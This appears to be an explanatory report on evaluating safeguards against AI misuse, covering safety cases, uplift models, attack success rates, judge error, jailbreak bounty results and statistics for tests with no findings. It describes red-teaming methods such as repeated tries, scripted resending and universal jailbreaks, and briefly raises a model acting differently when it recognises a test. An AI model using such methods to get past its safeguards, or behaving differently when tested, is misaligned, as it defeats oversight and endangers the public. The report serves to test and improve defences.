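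*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help with some large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The top claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant does not add more than a threshold amount of expected harm. Three claims support it. The first is that the assistant can add that much harm only by helping novices (people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000) along one particular route. The second is that the risk through that route stays below the threshold while the safeguards and certain procedures are in place. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place.

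Most of the argument concerns the middle claim, which depends on the test erring towards making the safeguards look weak. The requests must represent what real misusers would ask for. The testers must be more capable, on average, than individual novices, with comparable resources and a good reason to try. The safeguards in the test must not make the real ones look stronger than they are, and the model must behave in the test as it does with customers.

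The test produces a curve for each tester, relating the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. Testers may tackle the requests in any order and word them however they like. Judges score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). Constant account bans would make the curves erratic, so the testers keep their accounts, and the developer adds a time penalty whenever it would have banned them. A separate group of testers finds out how large that penalty should be.

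Clymer and colleagues feed the curves into what they call an uplift model. Let *a* be the number of attempts at the harm each year, *D* the damage from a successful attempt, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time people put in, and *p*(*t*) the probability that someone who puts in time *t* succeeds. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

and the uplift is *R* with the safeguarded assistant minus *R* with no assistant at all.

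In this model, safeguards affect only *p*. If a novice using an unrestricted assistant can make *Q* requests a day, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Safeguards add the evasion time *E*(*r*), so the novice reaches the same probability of success later:

*p*(safeguarded) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(unrestricted) at time *r*/*Q*

The published formula for the risk with no assistant uses the unrestricted assistant's curve for *p*. This is presumably a misprint, because with that curve the safeguarded assistant could never appear to add any harm.

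To illustrate the model with a simplified example and invented numbers, suppose 20 people a year attempt a certain large fraud, each success costs the victims $50 million, and anyone who works on it long enough has a 10% chance of success. Better help shortens the work, so more people persist.

| | Days of work needed | Share who persist that long | Expected harm per year | Added by the assistant |
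|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 5% | $5 million | None |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 15% | $15 million | $10 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 40% | $40 million | $35 million |

If the developer will tolerate an extra $12 million a year, it can release the assistant with safeguards but not without them. The red team supplies only one input to this verdict, the 30 days that evasion takes, and the verdict is just as sensitive to some of the others. If 25 people a year attempt the fraud instead of 20, the assistant adds $12.5 million and fails.

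The hypothetical developer's red team keeps testing after release, and if the developer predicts that risk will cross the threshold, it has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month was short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated all the safeguards suddenly collapsing. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed a long time to act on the model's help. They concede that this approach would not work for harms that take only a few days or a handful of requests.

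### What an outsider could attack

Writing out an argument like this makes concrete disagreements easier to spot, as researchers at the AI Security Institute found with a safety case about cyber attacks. The first two columns of the table below summarise parts of Clymer and colleagues' case, and the third lists possible evidence against each part.

| Claim | Evidence in the safety case | What a critic could produce |
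|---|---|---|
| The requests are representative | Expert assessment | Records of real misuse that include kinds of request missing from the test |
| The testers are more able than novices | Their credentials, pay for success, and no shares in the developer | A trial in which novices do as well as the testers |
| The test safeguards are a cautious stand-in for the real ones | Patches come more often in the test, but experts think novices can't use more than three answers a day | Evidence that misusers collect many answers in one day and use them later |
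| The model behaves the same way in tests | Reasons why deliberate deception is unlikely | Logs in which the model acts differently when it recognises a test |
| The developer fixes problems within a month | Its written procedures | The dates of earlier discoveries and repairs |
| The uplift model errs on the side of caution | Expert assessment | Sometimes crime figures, but mostly other experts |

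The claim about patches is one of the more vulnerable ones. In the test, the developer updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner. Real misusers face updates only every 24 hours. If they can benefit from 30 answers in an afternoon, the test makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. An outsider could check this by giving people a realistic task and counting how many answers they use.

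It is much harder to refute the experts' estimates of how many people will attempt a harm and how long they will persist. For example, the uplift model fixes the number of attempts each year, but an assistant that makes fraud easier may well tempt more people to try it. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false but say that developers can choose cautious values. They also warn that too much caution amounts to "crying wolf". They call the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but consider it generally more helpful than no model.

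Distrusting the developer's experts is not a very productive objection, so the developer should give critics something narrower to dispute. It can publish each expert's estimate and reasons, together with the value at which the verdict would change. In the fraud example, the assistant fails if there are more than 24 attempts a year. Critics can then argue that the number is probably above 24 without establishing the true number.

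### Choosing the threshold

AI developers can derive thresholds in much the same ways as railway engineers, who have long had to decide how safe a system must be. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), a company making a significant change to the railway could justify a risk by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the new system with a similar one already in use, or by estimating the risk explicitly.

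Starting from tolerable risk means deciding how much harm is acceptable and working back to a test score, as in the uplift model. A rougher version might justify the threshold in the running example. If experts think each fulfilled request saves a misuser 1.6 hours of work, then 25 requests save 40 hours, and someone who needs 40 hours to obtain them has saved no time. But this holds only for the first person to find a method. Once that person shares it, the next user may need only a few minutes, so the developer has good reason to choose a number below 25.

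This approach has the advantage of starting from harm, which is what people care about. But under the rail regulation, minor changes in assumptions must not lead to significantly different requirements, and the fraud estimate above would not meet that standard.

A baseline is easier to defend with data. The developer could require the new assistant to be at least as hard to misuse as the current one. Outsiders with access to both could repeat the comparison, and many errors, such as a lenient judge, would affect both scores. The rail regulation sensibly requires the older system to have proved acceptably safe in use, to have similar functions and to operate in similar conditions. An assistant with a poor safety record is therefore a bad baseline, and so is one that can't browse the web if the new one can.

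Baselines also go out of date quickly. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reported that the time AI Security Institute testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. A developer that had aimed to double the old time would have set a very low target.

The third source of thresholds is best current practice. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, defines a Minimal Standard for Safeguards that covers cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a designated set of readily accessible jailbreaks. Several leading models did not meet it. Similarly, signatories to the EU's Code accept in its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) that appropriate measures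 will often have to be at least state of the art.

A developer can hardly call a threshold based on best practice unattainable when a competitor has already met it, and setting one doesn't require estimating the number of future criminals. But the best available safeguards may still be inadequate. A sensible developer would treat best practice as the minimum, then roughly estimate the harm to see whether it needs a stricter threshold. The estimate may be poor, but the other two methods can't reveal that the whole industry is below an acceptable standard.

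Signatories to the EU Code specify their own criteria for acceptable risk, so they can be lenient. Publishing even a lenient threshold before the test is worthwhile, because it lets critics object before anyone knows whether the system will pass. Any later change to the threshold needs its own rules.

### Leaving room for exploration

A precise criterion could still narrow what testers look for, because those who know the result depends on 50 requests may ignore strange behaviour that doesn't help them reach 25.

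The objection is weaker than it looks for methods, because the criterion fixes what testers have to obtain but lets them try anything within the threat model to obtain it. The objection is stronger for unexpected kinds of harm, such as GPT-4o's voice imitation, which would probably not have been on any list of requests.

The developer can deal with this by also paying testers for open exploration that does not count towards the criterion. If each of the 20 testers gets ten extra hours, exploration takes up 200 of 1,000 hours. These hours should come after the scored 40, since testers who explored first would start the scored part with knowledge gained outside the time limit. Testers have no quota of findings while exploring, but they keep the same records. METR's template for developers' safety frameworks has a similar separation, with one part on standards for evaluations and another on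 exploratory research and open-ended red teaming.

Testers can use what they find in the extra hours to write requests for the next test. A serious discovery can also stop the current release, because a pass allows the executive to go ahead but doesn't require it. The one-fifth share is a guess. A developer whose assistant has just gained a new ability, such as speech, should probably reserve a larger share, because it knows less about which requests belong on the list.

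## Measuring attack success and attacker effort

The criterion for the chat assistant sets both a count (25 of the 50 requests) and a time limit (40 hours). Published red-teaming results often give only the count, as an attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved under a stated counting rule. Chouldechova and colleagues think these rates often can't support the conclusions people draw from them, such as that one system is safer than another or that a repair has worked.

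### What the rate estimates

Comparing attack success rates raises some of the same problems as comparing survival rates in clinical trials. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These percentages describe the patients in the trial, but doctors care about future patients, so they treat them as estimates of survival in a larger population. If the 65% turned out to be survival after two years, doctors would reject the comparison, and a larger trial with the same mismatch wouldn't help.

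An attack success rate also estimates a quantity in a larger population, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability. This probability depends on the success criteria (which replies count as harmful), the goal distribution (which requests attackers make, and how often) and the conditions (everything else that matters, such as the attackers' resources and the system's settings). Comparing two rates makes sense only if the probabilities they estimate are comparable and each rate validly measures its probability.

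In the running example, the 50 requests stand in for everything misusers might ask the assistant, and the experts' marks stand in for an ideal judgment of what would help them. The measured success rate also varies by chance. If 10 of the 50 requests succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 11% to 33%. More requests would narrow that interval, but they wouldn't help if they were unlike what misusers would ask.

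Chouldechova and colleagues found that some of the 160 "harmful" requests in a large comparison by Chu and colleagues are not clearly harmful. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it. Seven are borderline and two are harmless. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate above 80% in this category as evidence that attackers could get around OpenAI's ban.

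The choice of attacks can affect the measured success rate just as much. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers built by Anthropic that screen what users send to an assistant and what it sends back. For comparison, it also tested assistants with ordinary safety training but no classifiers. Against those assistants, about 14% of a random sample of human testers' attempts succeeded, compared with 86% of an automated set.

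The two tests differed in domain and grading, but the selection of attempts probably explains much of the gap. For the automated set, the researchers kept only attempts that worked on a model without safety training. On the human testers' attempts, even a model without safety training gave a sufficiently harmful answer only 16% of the time, so 14% was close to the maximum. The 16% is probably so low because the testers had often changed the question to get it past the classifiers.

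### How many tries count

Researchers usually report "attack success rate" as the share of goals achieved, rather than the share of attacks that succeed, as the name suggests. They may allow one try per goal or hundreds.

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attack methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. The new method scored 89% and the established one 31%. For the new method, Huang and colleagues generated 392 replies to each request, had a program choose the most promising one, and counted a success if the judge accepted it. For the established method, they generated a single reply to each request.

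If each try has the same chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance per try | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 99% | Almost 100% |

A request that succeeds only 1% of the time will therefore almost certainly succeed at least once in 392 tries. The counting rule alone could produce a gap as large as that between 31% and 89%. An attacker may well be able to make 392 tries, so the higher figure is valid, but it doesn't show which method is better. A fairer test would have given the rival method 392 tries as well, using the 500 versions of each request that it generates along the way.

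Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment. Under nearly all the settings they tried, a single reply succeeded about 20% of the time, but the success rate over 49 replies rose as the settings made replies more random. The extra randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from almost zero to a small chance for others.

Suppose one assistant always complies with 10 of 50 requests and never with the rest, while another complies with every request 20% of the time. Both score 20% on one try. If a request counts as a success when any of 49 tries works, the first still scores 20% and the second almost 100%.

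Repeated tries can also make an elaborate attack look more effective than it is. Chu and colleagues allowed about 50 tries for each of 17 attack methods, but only one for the unaltered requests used as a baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness set high, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%.

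The 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable because the judges differed. Some of the 83% must also be acceptable answers to harmless questions. Even so, a red team that reports its best result from 50 tries should also report the result of 50 plain repetitions.

The twelve-week test could produce equally confusing figures. Suppose the 20 testers make 30,000 attempts, and each moves on from a request after getting it fulfilled.

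| Counting rule | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 120 of 30,000 | 0.4% |
| Pairs of tester and request that end in success | 120 of 1,000 | 12% |
| Requests that the best tester gets fulfilled | 22 of 50 | 44% |
| Requests that at least one tester gets fulfilled | 31 of 50 | 62% |

All four rates come from the same logs. The developer's criterion uses the best tester's rate because the threat model is one person working alone, and by that rate the safeguards pass. If misusers share methods with each other, the 62% is closer to what they could achieve. If the rule weren't fixed in advance, a developer could report the 0.4% in its press release instead. If the developer keeps a log of every attempt, others can recalculate the result under a different rule. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this was often impossible with published studies.

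The developer also has to decide whether testers may resend a request. If every request had a 1% chance of being fulfilled on each try, a tester who sent each one 69 times could expect to succeed with 25, enough to fail the safeguards. Doing this by hand would mean sending a message every 42 seconds for 40 hours, but a script could do it much faster. The test should allow scripts, since the threat model doesn't rule them out.

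However, someone still has to recognise the one good reply among 69, which a novice may be unable to do. The developer could therefore let testers try as often as they like but submit only one reply per request for marking. Sharma and colleagues used a slightly more generous rule for most of their programme. Testers could submit once, learn which answers had passed, and then try again, though real attackers would rarely get such reliable feedback.

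### When the judge is wrong

Two outside experts can mark a thousand submissions, but large tests usually rely on a model as the judge. Such judges make two kinds of error. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If *a* is the true attack success probability, then with one try per request

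expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

If a fairly safe system has a true attack success rate of *a* = 0.05, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the expected measured rate is 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14, nearly three times the true rate. About two thirds of the reported successes are false alarms, because the judge scores far more failed attacks than successful ones.

Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

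*a* = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Here that is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.05, as it should be. In practice, people have to estimate both error rates by having experts re-mark a sample. Suppose the experts rule that 200 replies are harmless and the judge had counted 20 of them as successes. The estimated FPR is 10%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.6% to 14.9%. With the lower value, the corrected rate is about 9%. With the upper value, it is slightly negative, so false alarms could account for every reported success. To distinguish a 9% success rate from zero, a developer needs more than 200 expert verdicts or a more accurate judge.

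The formula does not cover tests that count the best of many tries, where false positives accumulate just as real successes do. If a judge grades every reply and has an independent 1% chance of mistaking each harmless one for a successful attack, a perfectly safe system will show an attack success rate of 39% over 50 tries and 98% over 392.

A judge's error rates can also differ between systems, even when its overall accuracy does not. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true success probability of 0.5, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The expected measured success rates are 0.60 for the first system and 0.46 for the second. It follows that the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system, and a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second. A reader who knew only the overall accuracy would wrongly conclude that the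 second system was safer. A report therefore needs to give both error rates separately for each system, and for each attack method if it compares methods.

Changing the judge has reversed the ranking of two models by attack success rate. In results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, a rule-based judge gave rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

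*AI Security Leaderboard* is one of the few studies to publish its automated judge's error rates for each system tested. FAR.AI's red team marked 600 replies by hand and compared its verdicts with the judge's. The judge missed similar shares of real successes against the two weaker systems, 24.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3. Its miss rate varied more by subject, at 33% in biology and 11% in cyber attacks.

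The 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no real successes, so they could not be used to estimate how many successes the judge would miss on the models that looked safest. FAR.AI's figures may also overstate the judge's accuracy, because after the first round of marking, reviewers re-examined only the replies on which the judge and the human had disagreed, which could only reduce the measured error.

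### Hours to a first success

Even a perfectly measured attack success rate gives little information about how hard the attackers had to work. Measures of effort fix a definition of success and record the time or money needed to meet it.

Sharma and colleagues recorded effort in a bounty programme in which Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers. They invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimate that 183 took an active part. To earn up to $15,000, participants had to find a universal jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A grading model compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unprotected model's average score.

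Participants submitted 113 reports, and none obtained passing answers to all ten questions. Nine reports had passing answers to more than six questions when the pass mark was half the unprotected model's level of detail, but none had more than five when it was the full level. The hardest question had a passing answer in only four reports, while the easiest had one in over 30.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They counted the blocks of time in which each participant used the system, then calibrated the count against participants' own estimates, which may have inflated the total. The average was about 26 hours for each of the 183 participants, so the result is good evidence about many people working for a few days but weaker evidence about one person working for six months.

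The protected assistant also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An assistant that refused everything would withstand any number of hours of attack, so a figure for attacker effort means little without the refusal rate. The researchers later built classifiers that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, but they tested those with automated attacks instead of another bounty.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. However, a software error had let through up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after a classifier flagged the answer, so the researchers did not count the report against the classifiers. That is fair when measuring the quality of the classifiers, but a measure of the whole product's safety should count the report, because attackers can exploit a failure in any component.

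### A second bounty and its small numbers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran similar bounties on four successive designs, this time with eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got passing answers to more than five of them.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
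|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | Four, after 27 hours on average |
| First redesign | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | One, after 100 hours |
| Second redesign | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None in the bounty |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | None |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. This version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four. The low refusal rate is impressive, but there is little evidence that this version is more robust than the two before it. If it were as vulnerable as the first redesign, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.75 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and at most one about 48% of the time. The designs also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed partway through.

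Rate and time can also give different rankings. The first and second redesigns had almost the same number of vulnerabilities per attempt, but testers found those in the second faster, in 33 hours on average, so it was weaker when measured by time. The 569,000 attempts by bounty hunters were also a poor guide to what a few specialists could do. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme, with substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for the second redesign that the bounty had missed.

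The time to the first success also depends on how many people are trying. Suppose every hour of work has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a universal jailbreak. Working in parallel, 20 testers would find the first jailbreak after about 50 hours on average, while 200 testers would find it after about five. The safeguards are the same and the total effort is about 1,000 hours in both cases. A report should therefore give the total hours, the number of testers and the hours the successful tester worked.

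### The clock and the price

The AI Security Institute largely avoids this problem by timing its own red team on successive models. The time the team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose 40-fold, which is real progress, but if the earlier time was ten minutes, the later one was still under seven hours. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That figure extends the earlier trend only if both tests covered the same kind of misuse.

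The time needed to jailbreak a system depends on the request, so a single figure cannot describe the whole system. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and that the time experts need to find them is rising only for certain models and categories of request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, gives a time of about ten minutes for requests that companies had put less work into blocking, and a range of about 30 minutes to five hours across providers. A company that publishes only its longest time is in effect choosing the goal distribution after the test.

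The institute's recorded times presumably exclude the years its testers spent learning their trade and building tools, so an amateur would need longer. The team has probably also become faster with practice, in which case the 40-fold rise understates how much the safeguards improved.

FAR.AI measures attacker effort in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, it estimates the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak with its toolkit at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it gives only a lower bound for those models. If a universal jailbreak exists among attacks of the kind it tested, finding it would cost at least $14,200, with 95% confidence.

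### How much a success is worth

None of these measures shows how much a successful attack would help the attacker, and attacks can make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two kinds of attack that got past the older classifiers. A judge that checks only for detail would count many of the wrong answers as successes. The loss of accuracy may be temporary, though. *AI Security Leaderboard*, which did not assess accuracy itself, cites newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable.

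Severity also depends on how many answers an attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues sketch a model in which a harmful project has a series of steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. In a simplified version where only detailed answers help, the chance of completing a ten-step project is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Safeguards that fail 60% of the time would still prevent nearly all such projects. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't retry or look elsewhere. With three tries at each step, the chance of getting a detailed answer rises to 94% per step, and the chance of finishing the project rises to about 52%. The researchers stress that their own model is only illustrative.

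| Measure | What it can support | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Comparing two versions of a system on the same requests, with the same number of tries and a judge of known accuracy | More tries, easier requests or a lenient judge raise it, and it counts trivial and dangerous replies alike |
| Time | Judging whether attackers with a given level of skill and patience would get through | It depends on who is testing and what tools they have, and says little about people who copy a known method |
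| Cost | Comparing an attack with an attacker's budget, or one system with another | FAR.AI's version leaves out labour and the cost of building the tools, and falls if access to the model gets cheaper |
| Severity | Deciding which faults to repair first, and whether even one success is too many | It relies on expert opinion, and graders may mistake long answers for useful ones |

When a single answer could do great harm, severity should come first, because a low average rate or a long average time is little reassurance. For most of the 50 requests in the running example, rate and time are enough, and the developer can report both by publishing each tester's curve, as in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. A reader who thinks 15 requests would be too many, or that real misusers would give up after ten hours, can then check the result against that standard.

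The curve also shows how close a pass was. The best tester got 22 requests fulfilled, three short of a fail. If that tester reached 22 in hour 12 and got no more in the remaining 28 hours, the safeguards might well have held much longer. If 15 of the 22 came in the last ten hours, the safeguards would have failed in hour 42 at the same pace of three requests every two hours.

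## Showing that a test with no findings could have found something

In the running example, the safeguards passed because none of the 20 testers got 25 requests fulfilled within 40 hours. How reassuring that is depends on how many people tried and how good they were at finding faults. Doctors face the same questions when a drug trial reports no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers of medical trials to ask how many patients took part, for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

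### What zero out of 20 rules out

The number of testers limits what the developer can conclude, even if each of them worked perfectly. Let *p* be the share of comparable people who would reach 25 requests in 40 hours. If the testers succeed or fail independently of each other, the probability that none of *n* testers succeeds is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability exactly 5%:

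(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If 20 testers all fail to break the safeguards, the 95% upper bound on the share of comparable people who could break them is 13.9%. With a higher share, 20 failures in a row would have been less than 5% likely. But if one person in eight could break them, all 20 testers would still fail about 7% of the time.

For larger *n*, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

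| Testers, none successful | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Lowering the figure from 14% to 1% would take 300 testers and 12,000 hours of work instead of 800. However, if the testers are more able than real misusers, as Clymer and colleagues' safety case requires, the misusers' success rate should be lower than the testers'.

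The bound is an upper limit on the true rate, not an estimate of it. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule of three for side effects that nobody saw in trials, even though it can make a side effect look more common than it is. With three testers and no successes, the bound would be 63% because the test is so small, so the figure is no reason to think the safeguards are weak.

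A test with no findings can be strong evidence against a common fault but almost no evidence against a rare one. Kaur gives the example of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that gave harmful replies to 1% of such prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of giving none across all 520. That chance rises to 59% if the rate is one in 1,000, and to 95% if it is one in 10,000. For rare and catastrophic harms, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

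When a developer has several layers of safeguards, multiplying the upper bounds on their failure rates assumes that messages that get past one layer are no more likely than others to get past the next. Suppose a filter blocks all 300 messages in one test, and the assistant itself refuses all 200 in a separate test. The bounds are about 1% and 1.5%, and their product is 0.015%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a more cautious result from 2020 that doesn't need the assumption. When harm requires both layers to fail, the developer adds the tests together and gets a bound of 3/500, or 0.6%, which is 40 times higher.

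### When trials are not independent

Counting attempts instead of people can also make the bound too low, because one tester's attempts may not be independent. Suppose that in another test, none of the 20 testers got any of the 50 requests fulfilled. That makes 1,000 pairs of tester and request, and if they were independent, at most 0.3% of pairs would succeed. But a tester who has no good idea for the first request may well have none for the other 49.

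Kaur argues that when testers adapt as they go, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last. A second trial requires starting again with a different tester, or at least with no information from the first attempt.

Benchmarks have a milder form of this problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to handle it. The standard error of a score is the typical amount it would vary by chance with a new set of questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller's formula accounts for how much the scores on questions about the same passage vary together. For DROP it gives a standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 given by the usual formula, so the benchmark is about as precise as one with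 1,000 unrelated questions.

Asking the same question repeatedly has limited value for the same reason. It averages out the randomness in a model's answers but doesn't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of questions. In an example where question difficulty is evenly spread, Miller shows that repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance. The software library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations.

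Miller's formulas are only a starting point for a null result, because they calculate the standard error from the differences between each score and the average. If every score is zero, all the differences are zero, and so is the standard error, as if the result were certain. This happens whether or not the scores are grouped.

A rough alternative is to reduce the number of trials before calculating the bound. Kaur divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of requests each tester tries and *ρ* measures how strongly one tester's results resemble each other. The table applies this to the test with 1,000 pairs and no successes.

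| Correlation *ρ* within each tester's results | Equivalent independent trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 1 (all succeed or all fail) | 20 | 13.9% |

Kaur describes the method as approximate and prefers to model the correlation directly. The beta-binomial distribution Kaur suggests gives a bound of about 0.9% for the middle row. The two methods' bounds differ by a factor of two, but both are well above 0.3%. Finding *ρ* is harder, because a test without any successes contains no information about it. The developer could take a value from an earlier test or publish the bound for several values.

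Testers may also share a blind spot, for example if all 20 learned their methods on the same course. In the extreme case where they would all succeed or all fail, the test amounts to a single trial and the bound is 95%. More testers would not fill gaps in the requests either, since everyone works on the same 50.

Published results often leave out what readers need to make these corrections. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its older model Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts had produced such a response. Readers can therefore calculate a failure rate per prompt but not per response, which is what users receive. In nine reports from leading developers, Kaur found just one result with exact counts of both failures and trials, and none that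 explained how the trials were related.

### A null result from a laboratory

A test can also miss a real effect because success is rarer than its organisers expected. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models without their safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary endpoint, the main result the researchers had chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

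The numbers are too small to prove that AI doesn't help novices. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned the trial for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it, a ratio of 2.15. That ratio lies inside the interval, so the trial did not rule out the relative effect it was meant to detect.

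The study did rule out the effect it was designed to detect, in absolute terms. The researchers had expected AI to add almost 22 percentage points to the success rate, but the published counts suggest a difference between −9 and +6 points. Whether the absolute or relative difference matters more depends on how many people would try. If thousands did, doubling a success rate of 6.6% would be alarming.

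Hong and colleagues calculated how often a trial like theirs would detect an effect, given how few people in the internet group succeeded. If AI doubled the odds of success, the trial would detect the effect only 36% of the time, rising to 73% if AI tripled them. They concede that the tasks were considerably harder for novices than expert opinion and pilot tests had suggested.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55.3% in the internet group. This difference was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

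After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches that of the primary result, but this estimate is for a single task rather than the whole sequence. It uses more of the data but deserves less trust than an analysis planned in advance, because researchers who choose a method late can choose one that suits them. The models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little with individual tasks, but the trial doesn't show whether they made novices more or less likely to finish the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the result as a worst case, because newer models and more practised users may do better.

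A developer can check beforehand that it is possible for testers to succeed. In the running example, it could give a few extra testers a copy of the assistant without safeguards. If they can't get 25 useful answers even from that copy, perhaps because the model knows too little or the judges are too strict, a pass is no evidence that the safeguards work. Kaur calls such a reference model a positive control, and says that developers routinely build them but almost never report how often the test procedure succeeds on them. The check is less reliable if the real system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

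### Planting faults and comparing lists

Testers who succeed with an unprotected copy may still miss a subtle weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red teams often miss faults, particularly when they have limited access or resources. One way to estimate how many they miss is to plant known faults, called seeded faults, and count how many the testers find.

The idea came to software from air defence. Radar operators spent long shifts waiting for aircraft that rarely appeared, so their systems added artificial ones to keep the operators alert and measure their performance. In 1970, the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg suggested hiding known errors in programs in the same way. He admitted that a bug was harder to imitate than an aircraft on a radar screen.

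For the chat assistant, someone outside the test team could make a copy that no customer can reach and switch off ten specific protections, such as the one against writing fake invoices. Suppose the testers find seven of the ten planted faults and 21 real ones. If they find real faults at the same rate, 21 is 70% of the total:

estimated real faults = 21 / (7/10) = 30

About nine real faults would then remain. If testers get a request fulfilled through a planted fault, that request must not count towards the 25 that would fail the safeguards.

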